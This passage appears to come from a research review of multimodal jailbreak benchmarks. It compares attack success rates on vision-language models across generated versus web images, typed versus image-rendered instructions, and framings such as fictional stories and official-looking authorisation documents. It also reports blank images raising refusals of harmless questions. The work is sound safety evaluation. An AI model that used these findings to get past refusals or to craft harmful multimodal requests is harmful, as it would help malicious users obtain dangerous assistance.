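### How MIS combines images and requests

Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, wrote the MIS requests so that the text is neutral and the harm appears only when a model connects the text with both images. One item on privacy shows a camera and a bedroom. Neither picture is harmful, but together with the text they amount to a request for help with secret filming. The team built the set in four steps:

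1. Two models extracted unsafe elements from the texts and images of existing safety benchmarks, MM-SafetyBench among them.
2. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model, wrote harmful questions that each involved two objects or activities. It then replaced these with phrases such as "object in the first image" and reworded any unsafe terms that remained.
3. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew the two objects. InternVL2.5-78B, a vision-language model, compared the pictures with the harmful question and rewrote the drawing instructions, and Stable Diffusion drew them again.
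4. Human reviewers and GPT-4o removed harmless, meaningless and duplicate items and sorted the rest. Items with dangerous text went into a training set. Items with neutral text became the *easy* subset (1,675 items) if the images showed something plainly harmful, and the *hard* subset (510 items) if they did not.

The team built the *real* subset by taking 100 of the test requests, keeping their text unchanged, and replacing the generated pictures with 200 images of the same objects from LAION-2B-en-research-safe, a collection of captioned web images.

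GPT-4o judged all the answers, counting an answer as unsafe if it gave dangerous help or failed to identify the risk. The attack success rate therefore includes answers that missed the risk but gave no dangerous help, which helps explain why many of the rates are so high.

| Attack success rate on MIS | Easy (generated) | Hard (generated) | Real (web images) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
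| Mantis-SIGLIP | 92.9% | 89.4% | 89% | 3.1 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 94.9% | 93.9% | 86% | 8.6 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 26.2% | 44.5% | 24% | 6.5 |
| Idefics3-8B | 91.8% | 81.2% | 88% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 88.1% | 87.1% | 74% | 13.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | 92.4% | 90.4% | 83% | 8.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 81.3% | 79.4% | 73% | 7.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 91.9% | 90.4% | 82% | 9.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.0% | 89.4% | 81% | 8.9 |
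| Qwen2-VL-72B | 93.2% | 92.4% | 83% | 10.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 80.1% | 84.5% | 76% | 5.1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 85.7% | 87.3% | 78% | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 46.2% | 65.3% | 42% | 8.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.3% | 39.4% | 21% | 16.8 |

The last column is a calculation from the published rates. The 100 requests came from the easy and hard subsets together, so a random draw would on average have a generated-image rate of

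(1,675 × easy rate + 510 × hard rate) / 2,185,

and the gap is this figure minus the real rate. It is positive for every model and averages 8.4 points. Ding and colleagues describe the real rates as "slightly lower", which is fair for most of the open models, since a drop from 90% to 81% leaves a model just as unfit for use. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate with web images is little more than half the rate with generated ones.

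Chance could explain some of these gaps. With 100 requests and a rate near 80%, the standard error is about 4 points, so a single model's gap has to reach roughly 8 points to be distinguishable from chance. About half of the gaps are that large. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 14 answered the same 100 requests. If those requests happened to be easier to refuse, every model's rate would fall together.

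The 100 requests in the real subset may well have been easier than the others. A request could enter that subset only if the collection held pictures of both its objects, which favours common objects. The mix of topics also matters, since most models did better on self-harm than on any other topic. The team already had generated pictures for the same 100 requests and could have removed the problem by reporting the success rate on those pictures alone. The published comparison uses the full easy and hard subsets instead.

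### Are the web images simply clearer?

Ding and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. The web images are generally simpler and contain only the named objects, and they are probably closer to the models' training images. Either could help a model recognise what an image shows and identify the risk.

GPT-4o's sorting of the safe answers gives this some support. It put safe answers that correctly identified the objects in both images in a separate category, and their share was higher on the real subset than on the easy one for 12 of the 14 models, rising from 58% to 74% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Irrelevant or incomplete answers made up at most 1% of the total on the real subset for all but two models, so the lower rates mostly don't come from models being safe by accident.

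Diffusion models can also produce simple pictures, such as a single candle on a bare table. The MIS pictures were less simple partly because, in the third step, InternVL rewrote the drawing instructions with the harmful question as context. The generated pictures therefore probably fit their requests more closely than the web images, which the team found by searching for an object. In Chen and colleagues' swapping experiment, making the images less relevant lowered one model's attack success rate by more than the average gap between the generated and web images. If relevance or clutter explains that gap, it might not appear in a benchmark such as MM-SafetyBench, whose pictures are generated from a short phrase.

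The filtering of the web images could also matter because the collection, as its name suggests, leaves out unsafe pictures. A request that originally came with a picture of a visibly dangerous object may have been paired with a milder version.

What the pictures show can make a larger difference than where they come from. GPT-4o failed on 46% of the easy items and 65% of the hard ones, although the same generator drew both. Its rate on the real subset is 4 points below the easy rate and 23 below the hard rate, so its gap depends heavily on how many of the 100 requests came from each. (The paper also states that most models failed less often on the easy subset than on the hard one, but in its results only five did.)

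Extra safety training complicates the comparison further because it can shrink the gap. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B, MiniCPM-V 2.6 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B in two ways, one using harmful text requests with safe answers and the other using VLGuard images with answers that explain the danger. The three models had gaps of about 8 or 9 points before this training, and by the same calculation the six trained versions had gaps of 0.3 to 4.2 points. A version of InternVL2.5-8B trained on text-only MIS-style questions failed more often on the web images (44%) than on the easy (34%) or hard (40%) subset.

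Low failure rates do not explain the smaller gaps. The text-trained Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro both failed on about 38% of the generated items, but Gemini had the largest gap. These results count somewhat against the idea that the 100 requests were just easier, because easier requests should have helped the trained versions too. They also make it hard to correct a benchmark score by subtracting a fixed amount.

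Ding and colleagues do not propose such a correction. They conclude that developers should improve their models' defences against synthetic images, which more and more benchmarks use.

### Web images with direct requests in NatureMMJail

The models in the MIS test date from 2024 or earlier, but *Dressed in Authority* reports results for newer ones. Its NatureMMJail set covers 32 scenarios in five categories of harm: cybercrime, dangerous substances, identity discrimination, property offences and violence. The team collected pictures for each scenario from Google Images, and GPT-4.1 wrote ten harmful requests for each picture, so the 2,500 pairs need only 250 different images.

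Only the images are natural in the pairs that the paper calls "naturally occurring". GPT-4.1 wrote the requests to be clearly malicious and closely connected to the picture, so they resemble the model-written requests in MemeSafetyBench. One pair combines a photograph of a morphine label with a request about making the drug illegally. Models may refuse such blunt requests more often than the vaguer ones that people write, in which case the rates for photographs underestimate how often a malicious user who uploads one would succeed.

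The team ran two baselines relevant to the origin of images. In the first, the model received the web image and the request unchanged. In the second, the team converted each pair into a text description and turned that into a generated image with text, using the method from MM-SafetyBench. The team tested three models on 500 pairs, 100 from each category, and GPT-4o on the full set. GPT-4o also judged the answers.

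| Attack success rate on NatureMMJail | Web image, direct request | Generated image with text | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.4% | 7.6% | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 7.8% | 15.8% | 8.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 18.6% | 24.4% | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o (full set, web-image rate calculated from the five categories) | 9.2% | 16.1% | 6.9 |

All four models had a higher rate with the generated images than with the web images. The rate doubled for Gemini 3, but the difference for GPT-5.1 was 11 requests out of 500, which could be chance. The web images did not produce a higher rate in any category, though GPT-5.1 had the same rate in both conditions for property offences.

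The category of harm often mattered more than the type of image. On the web images, Grok 4.1's failure rate was 47% for identity discrimination and averaged 11.5% across the other four categories. Identity discrimination accounted for half of its failures on those images. A different balance of topics would have changed its overall failure rate by more than the 5.8-point difference between the two baselines.

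### What else changes when a photograph becomes a generated image

The two baselines differ in more than where their pictures come from. According to *Contextual Image Attack* (2025), the MM-SafetyBench baseline by default uses Stable Diffusion pictures with the key phrase typeset on them.

In that method the prompt only refers to the phrase, so recasting a pair from NatureMMJail moves the harmful words from the prompt into the image, where refusals are often weaker. Converting the photograph to a text description also loses any details the description omits.

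Moving the words into the image could account for the whole difference in results. On the plainly harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench, adding the typeset phrase to a Stable Diffusion picture more than tripled LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers, although newer models resist typeset text much better.

Ambiguous pictures may have lowered the rate for the generated version, so the origin of the image might matter even more than the table suggests. To find out, the team would have needed a third baseline, with the key phrase typeset below the original web image and the same neutral prompt as in the generated version. The two versions would then have had different pictures but the same words in the same place.

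*Dressed in Authority* objects that generated images do not look like the images malicious users would send, and that many are too unclear to express the intended harm, which would make models look safer than they are. It does not claim that generated images inflate attack success rates. That conclusion is an inference from the baseline results, which the team collected to compare attack methods.

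### A check on other recent models

Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks*, tested four recent models on three sets of images, one generated and two natural. The generated set is a sample of 1,000 items from JailBreakV, each a Stable Diffusion picture with a caption at the bottom. One natural set, Forbidden Recipe, has 75 real images of weapons, explosives, drugs and banned tools, with a generic request for instructions on making whatever the image shows. The other has 300 explicit or violent images from Reddit, for which the model should write a toxic caption. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged all the answers. The rates for single, unaltered images were:

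| Attack success rate | JailBreakV sample (generated) | Forbidden Recipe (natural) | Reddit images (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.8% | 9.3% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 14.6% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 15.5% | 13.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17.8% | 15.3% | 14.0% |

The rates for Forbidden Recipe are within 3 points of those for the generated set on every model, and slightly higher for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those two models failed much less often on the Reddit images, but writing a toxic caption is a different task from giving instructions, so the lower rates are weak evidence about the images.

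Forbidden Recipe is a useful counterpart to NatureMMJail because its text does not name the harmful object, so the model has to identify it from the photograph. The harm in the JailBreakV sample is also mainly in the image, though Rashid and colleagues note that it lies mostly in the caption and that most of the pictures are harmless by themselves. In both sets, the advantage of natural images largely disappears. This is what one would expect if the location of the harmful words, rather than the origin of the picture, caused the difference in NatureMMJail.

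However, the requests differ between the sets, and Forbidden Recipe has only 75 images. One answer changes its rate by 1.3 points, and the standard error is about 4 points, so a real difference as large as the one for Gemini 3 in NatureMMJail could go unnoticed.

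## Whether an image's origin or its meaning changes the answer

Memes drew more harmful answers than generated images in Lee and colleagues' comparison, but web images drew fewer than generated images in MIS and NatureMMJail. Memes and web images are both natural, so origin alone can't easily explain both results. A photograph and a Stable Diffusion picture also differ in what they show, how clearly they show it and how well it fits the request, and any of these could change a model's answer.

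### Five properties that change together

At least five properties can change when a photograph replaces a generated picture, and each could move the attack success rate in either direction.

| Property | How it could raise the rate | How it could lower the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The model had little safety training on images from this source | The developer trained the model to refuse images that look like this |
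| Visual quality | The model can make out more of a harmful scene | The model spots a danger that a blurred or distorted picture would hide |
| Relevance to the request | The picture gives the request a context or an apparent justification | The picture adds a second warning sign to the one in the text |
| Clarity | The model understands what the user wants | The model understands that what the user wants is harmful |
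| Embedded text | Harmful words reach the model through the image, where its refusals may be weaker | The words remove any doubt about the harmful intent |

Origin here means only whether a camera or a generator produced the picture. Two otherwise matching pictures could still differ in the fine texture that generators leave behind, which an image encoder may detect even if a person can't see it.

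Clarity and relevance are easy to confuse. A sharp photograph of a kitchen knife is clear but irrelevant to a request about tax fraud. A generated picture of a man at a desk may be relevant but too vague to suggest fraud.

Image clarity matters more in MM-SafetyBench, where the picture contains part of the request, than in MemeSafetyBench, where the text states all of it. Replacing generated pictures with clearer photographs could therefore change MM-SafetyBench results a lot and MemeSafetyBench results very little.

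### Six kinds of image in an early comparison

Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SafeBench*, were among the first to vary the picture while keeping the text the same. (Their test set is unrelated to the SafeBench that Gong and colleagues built for FigStep.) They took 500 harmful requests and paired each with six images:

- a solid black image;
- a solid white image;
- random coloured noise;
- an unrelated picture, such as a medical image with a request about physical harm;
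- a picture that Stable Diffusion 3 drew from keywords in the request;
- a picture that Stable Diffusion 3 drew from a full description of the request.

For the last kind, a language model wrote the description and a vision-language model described the finished picture. If the two descriptions did not match, the vision-language model suggested changes and Stable Diffusion drew the picture again.

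The pictures drawn from full descriptions led to the most unsafe answers. The same generator drew the keyword pictures, so origin cannot explain why those led to fewer. The models also did not need the pictures to understand the request, because the text already stated it. A picture that closely fits the request therefore seems to weaken refusals even when it adds no information. Ying and colleagues show the rates only in a chart, which makes the size of the effect hard to judge. The models they discuss in this comparison are open ones from 2024 or earlier.

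Among the four unrelated images, black images had the highest attack success rate on CogVLM and the lowest on LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B. A test that uses a single blank image as its baseline could therefore overstate the effect of a meaningful picture on one model and understate it on another.

### Image and framing in MMJailBench

A much larger test from August 2026, *MMJailBench*, varies the picture and the wording separately. It combines 272 harmful intents with six ways of framing the request, five kinds of relevant image and two ways of carrying the instruction (typed, or rendered as text in the image). Every combination appears once, which gives

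272 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 16,320

inputs per model, and 261,120 answers from 16 models. GPT-5, itself one of the 16, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. Scores of 4 and 5 counted as successes. On a sample that human experts also scored, the two attack success rates differed by only 0.3 points.

In a separate comparison, the team replaced the relevant images with blank images, noise, pictures of nature or no image at all:

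| Image | Attack success rate | Change from no image, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | – |
| Nature | 35.5% | 0.7 |
| Noise | 35.5% | 0.8 |
| Blank | 37.0% | 2.2 |
| Dangerous context | 43.2% | 8.5 |
| Professional role | 43.6% | 8.8 |
| Task scenario | 44.9% | 10.1 |
| Identity credential | 45.2% | 10.5 |
| Authorisation document | 47.7% | 13.0 |

Images unrelated to the request barely changed the rate, while relevant images raised it by 8 to 13 points. This is the best evidence so far that an image's meaning matters more, on average, than whether there is an image. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception because its rate was relatively high with no image.

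The comparison provides little evidence about photographs, because all five kinds of relevant image are generated. For each intent, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote a description and an instruction for the generator. Z-Image-Turbo then generated the dangers, work scenes and roles, and FLUX.2 generated the credentials and documents, which need legible text. *MMJailBench* does not state whether its pictures of nature are photographs. If they are, the 7.7-point gap between nature and dangerous context could be due to origin as well as relevance. Relevance is still the more likely cause, since noise, which is not photographic, had almost exactly the same rate as nature.

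The higher rate for authorisation documents is harder to interpret. The team suggests that models treat documents that look official as credible. But the documents and credentials also contain text and were made with a different generator than the other three kinds of image, so the words or the style could have caused the difference.

The difference is also smaller in the benchmark's main results. Averaged across the 16 models, the published rates are 46.7% for authorisation documents, 45.3% for dangerous contexts and 44.0% for professional roles. The five kinds span 2.7 points, compared with 4.5 in the table above. Documents had the highest rate of the five for eight models but the lowest for Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.1V-9B, so a developer could not assume from the average that official-looking documents are a particular model's main weakness.

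### Wording matters more than the picture

The way a request was framed had a much larger effect than the image. For the same harmful intents, the attack success rate averaged over the 16 models was 23% when the text assigned the model a system role and 64% when it asked for a fictional story. The choice among the five relevant images changed a model's rate by 5.7 percentage points on average and by 11.3 at most.

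If one test set pairs photographs with blunt questions and another pairs generated images with elaborate stories, the wording alone could produce a gap in their results several times larger than any effect of the images. Language models wrote the requests in NatureMMJail and MemeSafetyBench specifically for each set, so their rates are not comparable with each other or with those of MM-SafetyBench.

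All six framings disguise the request, so the 34.8% rate without an image is the rate for disguised requests, and the table shows what an image adds to the disguise. An image might have a larger effect on a plain request, which has no other justification, or a smaller one, because the model refuses it anyway.

The kind of image made little difference to GPT-5 in absolute terms. Its attack success rate averaged 2.2% and ranged from 1.7% to 2.5% across the five relevant kinds. Each rate is based on 3,264 answers, so the 0.8-point spread amounts to about 26 harmful answers, and some of it is probably chance. Framing, by comparison, changed GPT-5's rate by 8.8 points.

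GPT-5's rate of harmful answers was 1.7% with the best kind of image and 2.5% with the worst. The difference is small in points, but if it is real, GPT-5 gave harmful answers almost one and a half times as often with the worst kind. A developer deciding whether the model is safe enough to release might make the same decision at either rate, but the difference would matter to one estimating the number of harmful answers across millions of requests. Both rates are for relevant, generated images, so the rate with photographs could fall outside this range.

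### Size and colour can also change a refusal

The small average effect of blank images in *MMJailBench* could be the result of large effects in opposite directions cancelling out. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models the same text with and without a blank image, and several models were more likely to refuse with the image.

Most of the tests used harmless questions that sound risky, for example about privacy or self-harm. Attaching a blank image raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on 100 such questions from 12% to 63%, and GPT-4o mini's from 12% to 46%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate hardly changed (16% to 13%). On a matching set of harmful requests, the blank image lowered the attack success rate by 5 to 18 percentage points.

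Li and colleagues saw the reverse in LLaVA-1.5, which gave harmful answers twice as often with a blank image as with none. The direction of the effect also varied among the newer open models. Adding an image can therefore make a model more or less cautious whatever the image shows, so comparing "no image" with "photograph" mixes that effect with the effect of what the photograph shows.

An image's size alone can also affect how often a model refuses. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54% of the harmless questions as text, 73% with a blank square 256 pixels wide and 86% with one 1,536 pixels wide. A larger image takes up more of the model's input, so Zhang, Feng and colleagues also padded the text with neutral sentences to match that length. The refusal rate never rose above 54%, which rules out length as the explanation.

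Colour also changed refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 63% of the time with a line drawing unrelated to the questions, compared with 34% with a blank image. The drawing was larger than the blank image, so its content may not be the only reason for the difference.

These results matter for any test that swaps generated images for photographs. MM-SafetyBench's Stable Diffusion pictures are all 1,024 pixels square, while web images come in many sizes. If a model refuses more often when the image is larger, a set of large photographs could make it look safer regardless of their content or origin. Researchers can remove this problem by resizing the images to match. The study tested only blank images and drawings, so the size of the effect for photographs is unknown.

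### Redrawing the MM-SafetyBench images

Generated images also differ greatly from one another. *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces MM-SafetyBench++, a new version of MM-SafetyBench with pictures from Qwen-Image, a newer generator. The attack success rate rose from 22.7% on the original pictures to 41.0% on the new ones.

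MM-SafetyBench++ keeps only six of the original 13 scenarios: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and sexual content. The paper does not name the model behind the two rates, but one of them, 22.72%, is also the rate it reports for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the original Stable Diffusion pictures, so the comparison probably uses only that model.

Zhang, He and colleagues attribute the rise to more faithful images, but they changed the prompts as well as the generator. The prompts for the original pictures were "A photo of" followed by a short phrase. For the new ones, the team expanded each phrase into a detailed description of actions, surroundings and objects. The new pictures may be sharper, but they also show more and probably fit the request better. The fuller descriptions are a possible cause of the rise, because in Ying and colleagues' earlier comparison, a fuller description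 had an effect even with the same generator.

The team reports three automatic scores to show that the new pictures are better. CLIPScore and BLIP2Score, which measure how well a picture matches a text, rose from 0.21 to 0.25 and from 0.52 to 0.67, respectively. The Inception Score fell from 13.5 to 8.3, which the team also counts as an improvement.

That is the opposite of the usual reading. The Inception Score uses an image classifier and is

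exp( average over pictures x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ),

where p(y|x) gives the classifier's probabilities for what picture x shows, p(y) is the average of these over all pictures, and KL measures how far apart the two are. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each picture and the pictures cover many different things. Researchers therefore normally treat a higher score as better.

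The team attributes the fall in the score to the pictures changing from single objects to richer scenes. A crowded scene can make the classifier less certain and lower the score, but so can distorted or repetitive pictures. The fall is therefore compatible with better test images but isn't evidence for them. The two matching scores are more useful, and they support an improvement in relevance or clarity more than in realism.

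Whatever the cause, the rate rose by 18 points between two sets of generated images. That is more than twice the average gap between generated and web images in MIS, and almost four times the gap between memes and generated images plus text in Lee and colleagues' comparison. This is a single comparison, probably on one model, but it shows that treating "generated images" as one category can be misleading. The same benchmark of photographs could look harder than the original MM-SafetyBench and easier than the new version.

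### Adding words to the scene

MM-SafetyBench++ also has a second version of each picture, in which Qwen-Image writes the harmful phrase into the scene, for example on a sign. The requests stay the same. The refusal rates on the unsafe requests, averaged here over the six scenarios, show how models responded to the added words:

| Refusal rate on MM-SafetyBench++ | Picture only | Picture with the phrase in the scene |
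|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21% | 28% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 31% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63% | 82% |

All five models refused more often when the image included the harmful phrase as text. Refusal rates rose by 17 to 20 points for the three models that already refused most often. The text apparently made the danger easier for these models to recognise.

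A higher refusal rate does not necessarily mean a lower attack success rate. Words in an image also help a model understand what the user wants, so it may refuse some requests it would otherwise have misread and answered harmlessly, and give harmful answers to others. On the original MM-SafetyBench pictures, Zhang, He and colleagues found that adding the typeset phrase raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attack success rate from 23% to 33%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's from 21% to 58%. Any such rise was limited for Qwen3-VL-8B, however. It refused 82% of the requests with the phrase in the scene, so at most 18% could have succeeded.

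The effect of embedded text depends on how well a model recognises harm as well as how well it reads. A captioned meme or a photograph of a sign could be more dangerous than a plain photograph with an older model but less dangerous with a newer one.

### When a failed attack is a failed illustration

Unclear pictures can also make a model look safe by accident, because a model that misreads the picture may give a harmless answer without refusing anything. *Dressed in Authority* reports that one generated picture was supposed to show someone hacking into a database, but ChatGPT and Gemini could read it as a picture of archiving documents.

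The team got its 70.2% figure for ambiguous images from MM-SafetyBench pictures that it redrew with a stronger diffusion model. GPT-4.1 checked whether each redrawn picture expressed the intended meaning. Some harmful acts are hard to draw with any generator. Hacking, for example, can look the same as ordinary office work.

A simple model shows what this does to a benchmark. Let *c* be the share of pictures that the tested model understands, and *h* the share of the understood requests that it helps with. If it never gives harmful help when it misunderstands, then

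attack success rate = c × h.

Suppose a model helps with half of the harmful requests it understands. If it understands 45% of the pictures, its attack success rate is about 23%. If clearer pictures raise that share to 82%, the rate becomes 41%. These are roughly the two rates from the MM-SafetyBench redraw, so clearer pictures could in principle explain the whole increase without any change in the model's willingness to help. The redraw could also have changed that willingness, for example by making the pictures more relevant, and the published rates don't show how much each effect contributed.

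The 70.2% figure should not be used directly as *c* in this formula. GPT-4.1 judged whether a picture expressed a meaning, but a tested model also receives the question, which may clarify an ambiguous picture, as can *MM-SafetyBench*'s typeset text. GPT-4.1 may also find a picture ambiguous that another model interprets correctly, or the reverse.

Models may still often misread the new pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused about 21% of the unsafe requests in MM-SafetyBench++ when the pictures had no text. If the 41% attack success rate is for the same model and pictures, about 38% of its answers were neither refusals nor successful attacks. Some of these were probably vague or cautious, but in others the model may have misread the picture and answered a different question.

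Clearer pictures do not always raise the attack success rate. In MIS, most models identified objects more often in the web images than in the synthetic ones, yet failed less often on the web images. The MIS judge counted a missed danger as unsafe, so a model could fail by misreading a picture. In MM-SafetyBench, the same misreading would usually count as safe. An unclear picture can therefore make a model look better or worse, depending on how the benchmark scores misunderstandings.

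*MMJailBench* deals with part of this problem by having its judge mark answers that show the model did not understand the input. It then calculates a second rate,

successes / (all inputs − misunderstood inputs),

which leaves the misreadings out. When the instruction was typed, the judge marked only 0.4% of inputs as misunderstood, since the model did not depend on the picture to know what the user wanted. The correction would make a bigger difference in a set like MM-SafetyBench, where the picture carries part of the request.

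The correction has a weakness when two tests use different pictures. A model may understand vague pictures only for the requests that are easiest to draw, such as those about weapons, so the correction would exclude requests about fraud. The corrected rates for the two tests would then cover different requests. To avoid this, researchers would have to compare the rates only on requests that the model understood with both kinds of picture.

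### What is left for origin to explain

In *MMJailBench*, replacing an unrelated image with a relevant one raised the average attack success rate by 6 to 12 points. The redrawn MM-SafetyBench pictures raised it by 18 points. In the earlier comparisons, generated and natural images differed by an average of about 5 points for memes, 8 for MIS and 6 for NatureMMJail. Differences in meaning are therefore large enough to account for all three gaps. They can also make either kind of image more effective, which would explain why memes appeared more dangerous than generated images and web images appeared less dangerous.

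Origin may still have an effect that these studies would not have detected. A model might, for example, treat a photograph of a forged letter differently from a generated picture of the same letter. Ying and colleagues compared two kinds of Stable Diffusion picture, MM-SafetyBench++ replaced generated pictures with other generated pictures, and the relevant images in *MMJailBench* are all generated. The studies that did compare natural and generated images also changed the relevance, the clarity or the place of the harmful words.

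To vary origin alone, a test would need pairs of images, one from a camera and one from a generator, with the same objects, arrangement, legible text and size. The tested model would also have to describe both images the same way, to rule out misreading as the cause of any difference in its answers.

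## Whether typeset text stands in for screenshots and documents

Many of the images people show a model are of text, such as a screenshot of an email, a tenancy agreement, a till receipt or a hospital letter. In most jailbreak tests, the closest equivalent is a typeset image. The studies that come nearest to testing whether typeset images are an adequate substitute compare typed text with text the researchers rendered as images. None of them shows a model the same words in a real document.

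### What a typeset image leaves out

A FigStep-style image contains only a request. In a screenshot of a group chat, the same request would appear among names, times and jokes, and the model would have to identify which words matter. Layout also affects meaning in a real document. A number on a receipt may be a price, a discount or part of a card number, depending on its position.

Real documents are also harder to read. People photograph them at an angle, receipts fade and handwriting varies. Even a clean page can lose detail when it is resized for the model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, scaled every test image to 1,024 pixels on its longest side. At that size, an A4 page has about 88 pixels per inch, and 10-point type is about 12 pixels high. A typeset image of a single sentence can use letters several times as large.

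A letter may also have a letterhead, a stamp or a signature. In *MMJailBench*, authorisation documents raised the attack success rate more than any other kind of image, but an image generator had drawn them all. Simpler marks may matter too. Zhang, Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem (2026) in which the refusal rate was 73.1% when a red circle marked part of a scene and 41.8% when the circle was white.

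Typeset jailbreaks also differ from screenshots and documents in who wrote the text. A typeset jailbreak puts the user's own request in an image, while a letter or web page usually contains someone else's words, and the user types a separate question about them. The model can then fail in other ways. It may refuse a harmless question because the letter is unpleasant, or obey an instruction in the text that the user never noticed. The attack success rate on typeset images doesn't measure either failure.

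### The same instruction typed and rendered

Early tests, such as those of LLaVA-1.5 on MM-SafetyBench, suggested that typeset text was the stronger way to get past a model's refusals. *MMJailBench* tested whether this holds for 16 newer models. It presented each harmful instruction both as typed text beside a picture and as text rendered in a standard layout and joined to the same picture.

| Form of the instruction | Answers | Misunderstood inputs | Attack success rate | Rate without misunderstood inputs |
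|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 130,560 | 0.37% | 50.70% | 50.89% |
| Rendered in the image | 130,560 | 4.14% | 40.59% | 42.34% |

Instructions rendered as images succeeded less often than typed text, by 10.1 percentage points. Typed text succeeded more often in all 18 subcategories of harm, and the gap ranged from 5.8 points for medical and legal advice to 12.5 for disinformation.

Some of the rendered instructions failed because the model misread them. The judge marked answers that only transcribed the image, repeated the prompt or made no sense, and these made up 4.14% of the answers to rendered instructions. Dividing the attack success rate by the remaining 95.86% gives the corrected rate:

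40.59 / 0.9586 = 42.34.

This is about 52,990 successes out of 125,160 understood inputs. The same correction raises the rate for typed text only slightly, from 50.70% to 50.89% (50.70 / 0.9963), so the gap shrinks from 10.1 to about 8.5 points.

The misreadings that the judge marked cannot explain the rest of the gap. Even if the models had understood all of those inputs and answered every one harmfully, the rate for rendered instructions would have been only 44.7%. The judge may have missed subtler errors, though, such as a model skipping a line and answering a milder question. Its labels also differed from those of human experts on 3.7% of the sample they checked for misunderstandings, which is nearly as large as the share of misreadings it was used to measure.

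### How far the models differ

The gap between typed and rendered instructions ranged from 0.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 50.5 points for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. The published figures for single models give only the size of each gap, but the averages reveal some of the directions. Let T be the sum of the gaps for models on which typed text did better, and R the sum for models on which rendered text did better. Then

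T + R = 212.5 and T − R = 16 × 10.11 ≈ 161.8,

which makes R about 25 points. The three largest gaps are all bigger than that, so typed text must have done better on those three models. Their approximate rates follow from each model's overall average:

| Calculated attack success rate | Typed | Rendered |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 67% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 13% |

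These three models account for almost three quarters of typed text's average advantage. On the other 13 models, typed instructions succeeded only about 3 points more often on average. Rendered text must have done better on at least two of those 13, because none of their gaps is as large as 25 points.

Misreading may also have been much more common in some models than in others. Each model received 8,160 rendered instructions. If one model accounted for half of all misreadings, it would have misread a third of its rendered instructions, and its rate would need a much larger correction than the average. A low rate for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 could therefore partly reflect poor reading.

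These results contradict the general belief that rendered text is the stronger route, but they do not show that it is weaker for every model. Joining text to a picture may also change the image's size, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that a change in size alone can alter refusals. In their tests, an irrelevant image still had an effect when the prompt told the model to disregard it.

### Plain requests and disguised ones

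In other comparisons, rendered text has a small advantage. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) found that rendering harmful requests as images raised the attack success rate by 7 points on average.

Li, Zhang and colleagues measured refusals instead. They gave ten models 472 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench and HarmBench, a collection of harmful text requests, in several forms. One form was typed text with no image, and another put the request in an image, with typed text that neutrally asked for the steps of the activity shown. On average, the models refused 93% of the typed requests and 88% of those in images. Eight of the ten refused less often when the request was in the image. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had the largest drop, from 79% to 62%, while Gemma-4-31B's refusal rate rose from 94.5% to 99.5%.

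These results may differ from those in *MMJailBench* because the types of request differ. All of *MMJailBench*'s instructions disguise the harmful intent, and about half of the typed ones succeeded. A disguise may be less effective when the model first has to extract it from an image. Models already refuse most plain typed requests, so putting them in an image can hardly make them less successful. This explanation is a guess, because the studies also used different models and judges, and fewer refusals do not necessarily mean more harmful answers.

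The average results of *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a multilingual test, agree with those of *MMJailBench*. The attack success rate was 47% when the typed text expressed the harmful intent and 32% when the image was the main source of risk. In the second group, images that combined pictures and text had the highest rate, followed by typeset images and then pictures alone. These comparisons are between groups of inputs rather than two forms of the same instruction, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of rendering.

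Li, Zhang and colleagues rendered text as standard type, as handwriting and as a poster. These styles are closer to the variety of real documents than FigStep's plain letters, but the main results give a single rate for rendered text, so they don't show whether models answer a handwritten request differently from a printed one. Software-made handwriting would also lack the crossings-out and uneven lines of a real note.

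### Text on a blank background and text in a scene

Words in a photograph usually have something around them. The original MM-SafetyBench offers a simple version of this comparison, because it shows each key phrase both with and without a picture. Zhang, He and colleagues ran all three of its image types on three open models:

| Attack success rate on the original MM-SafetyBench | Picture only | Typeset phrase only | Picture with typeset phrase |
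|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21% | 66% | 58% |
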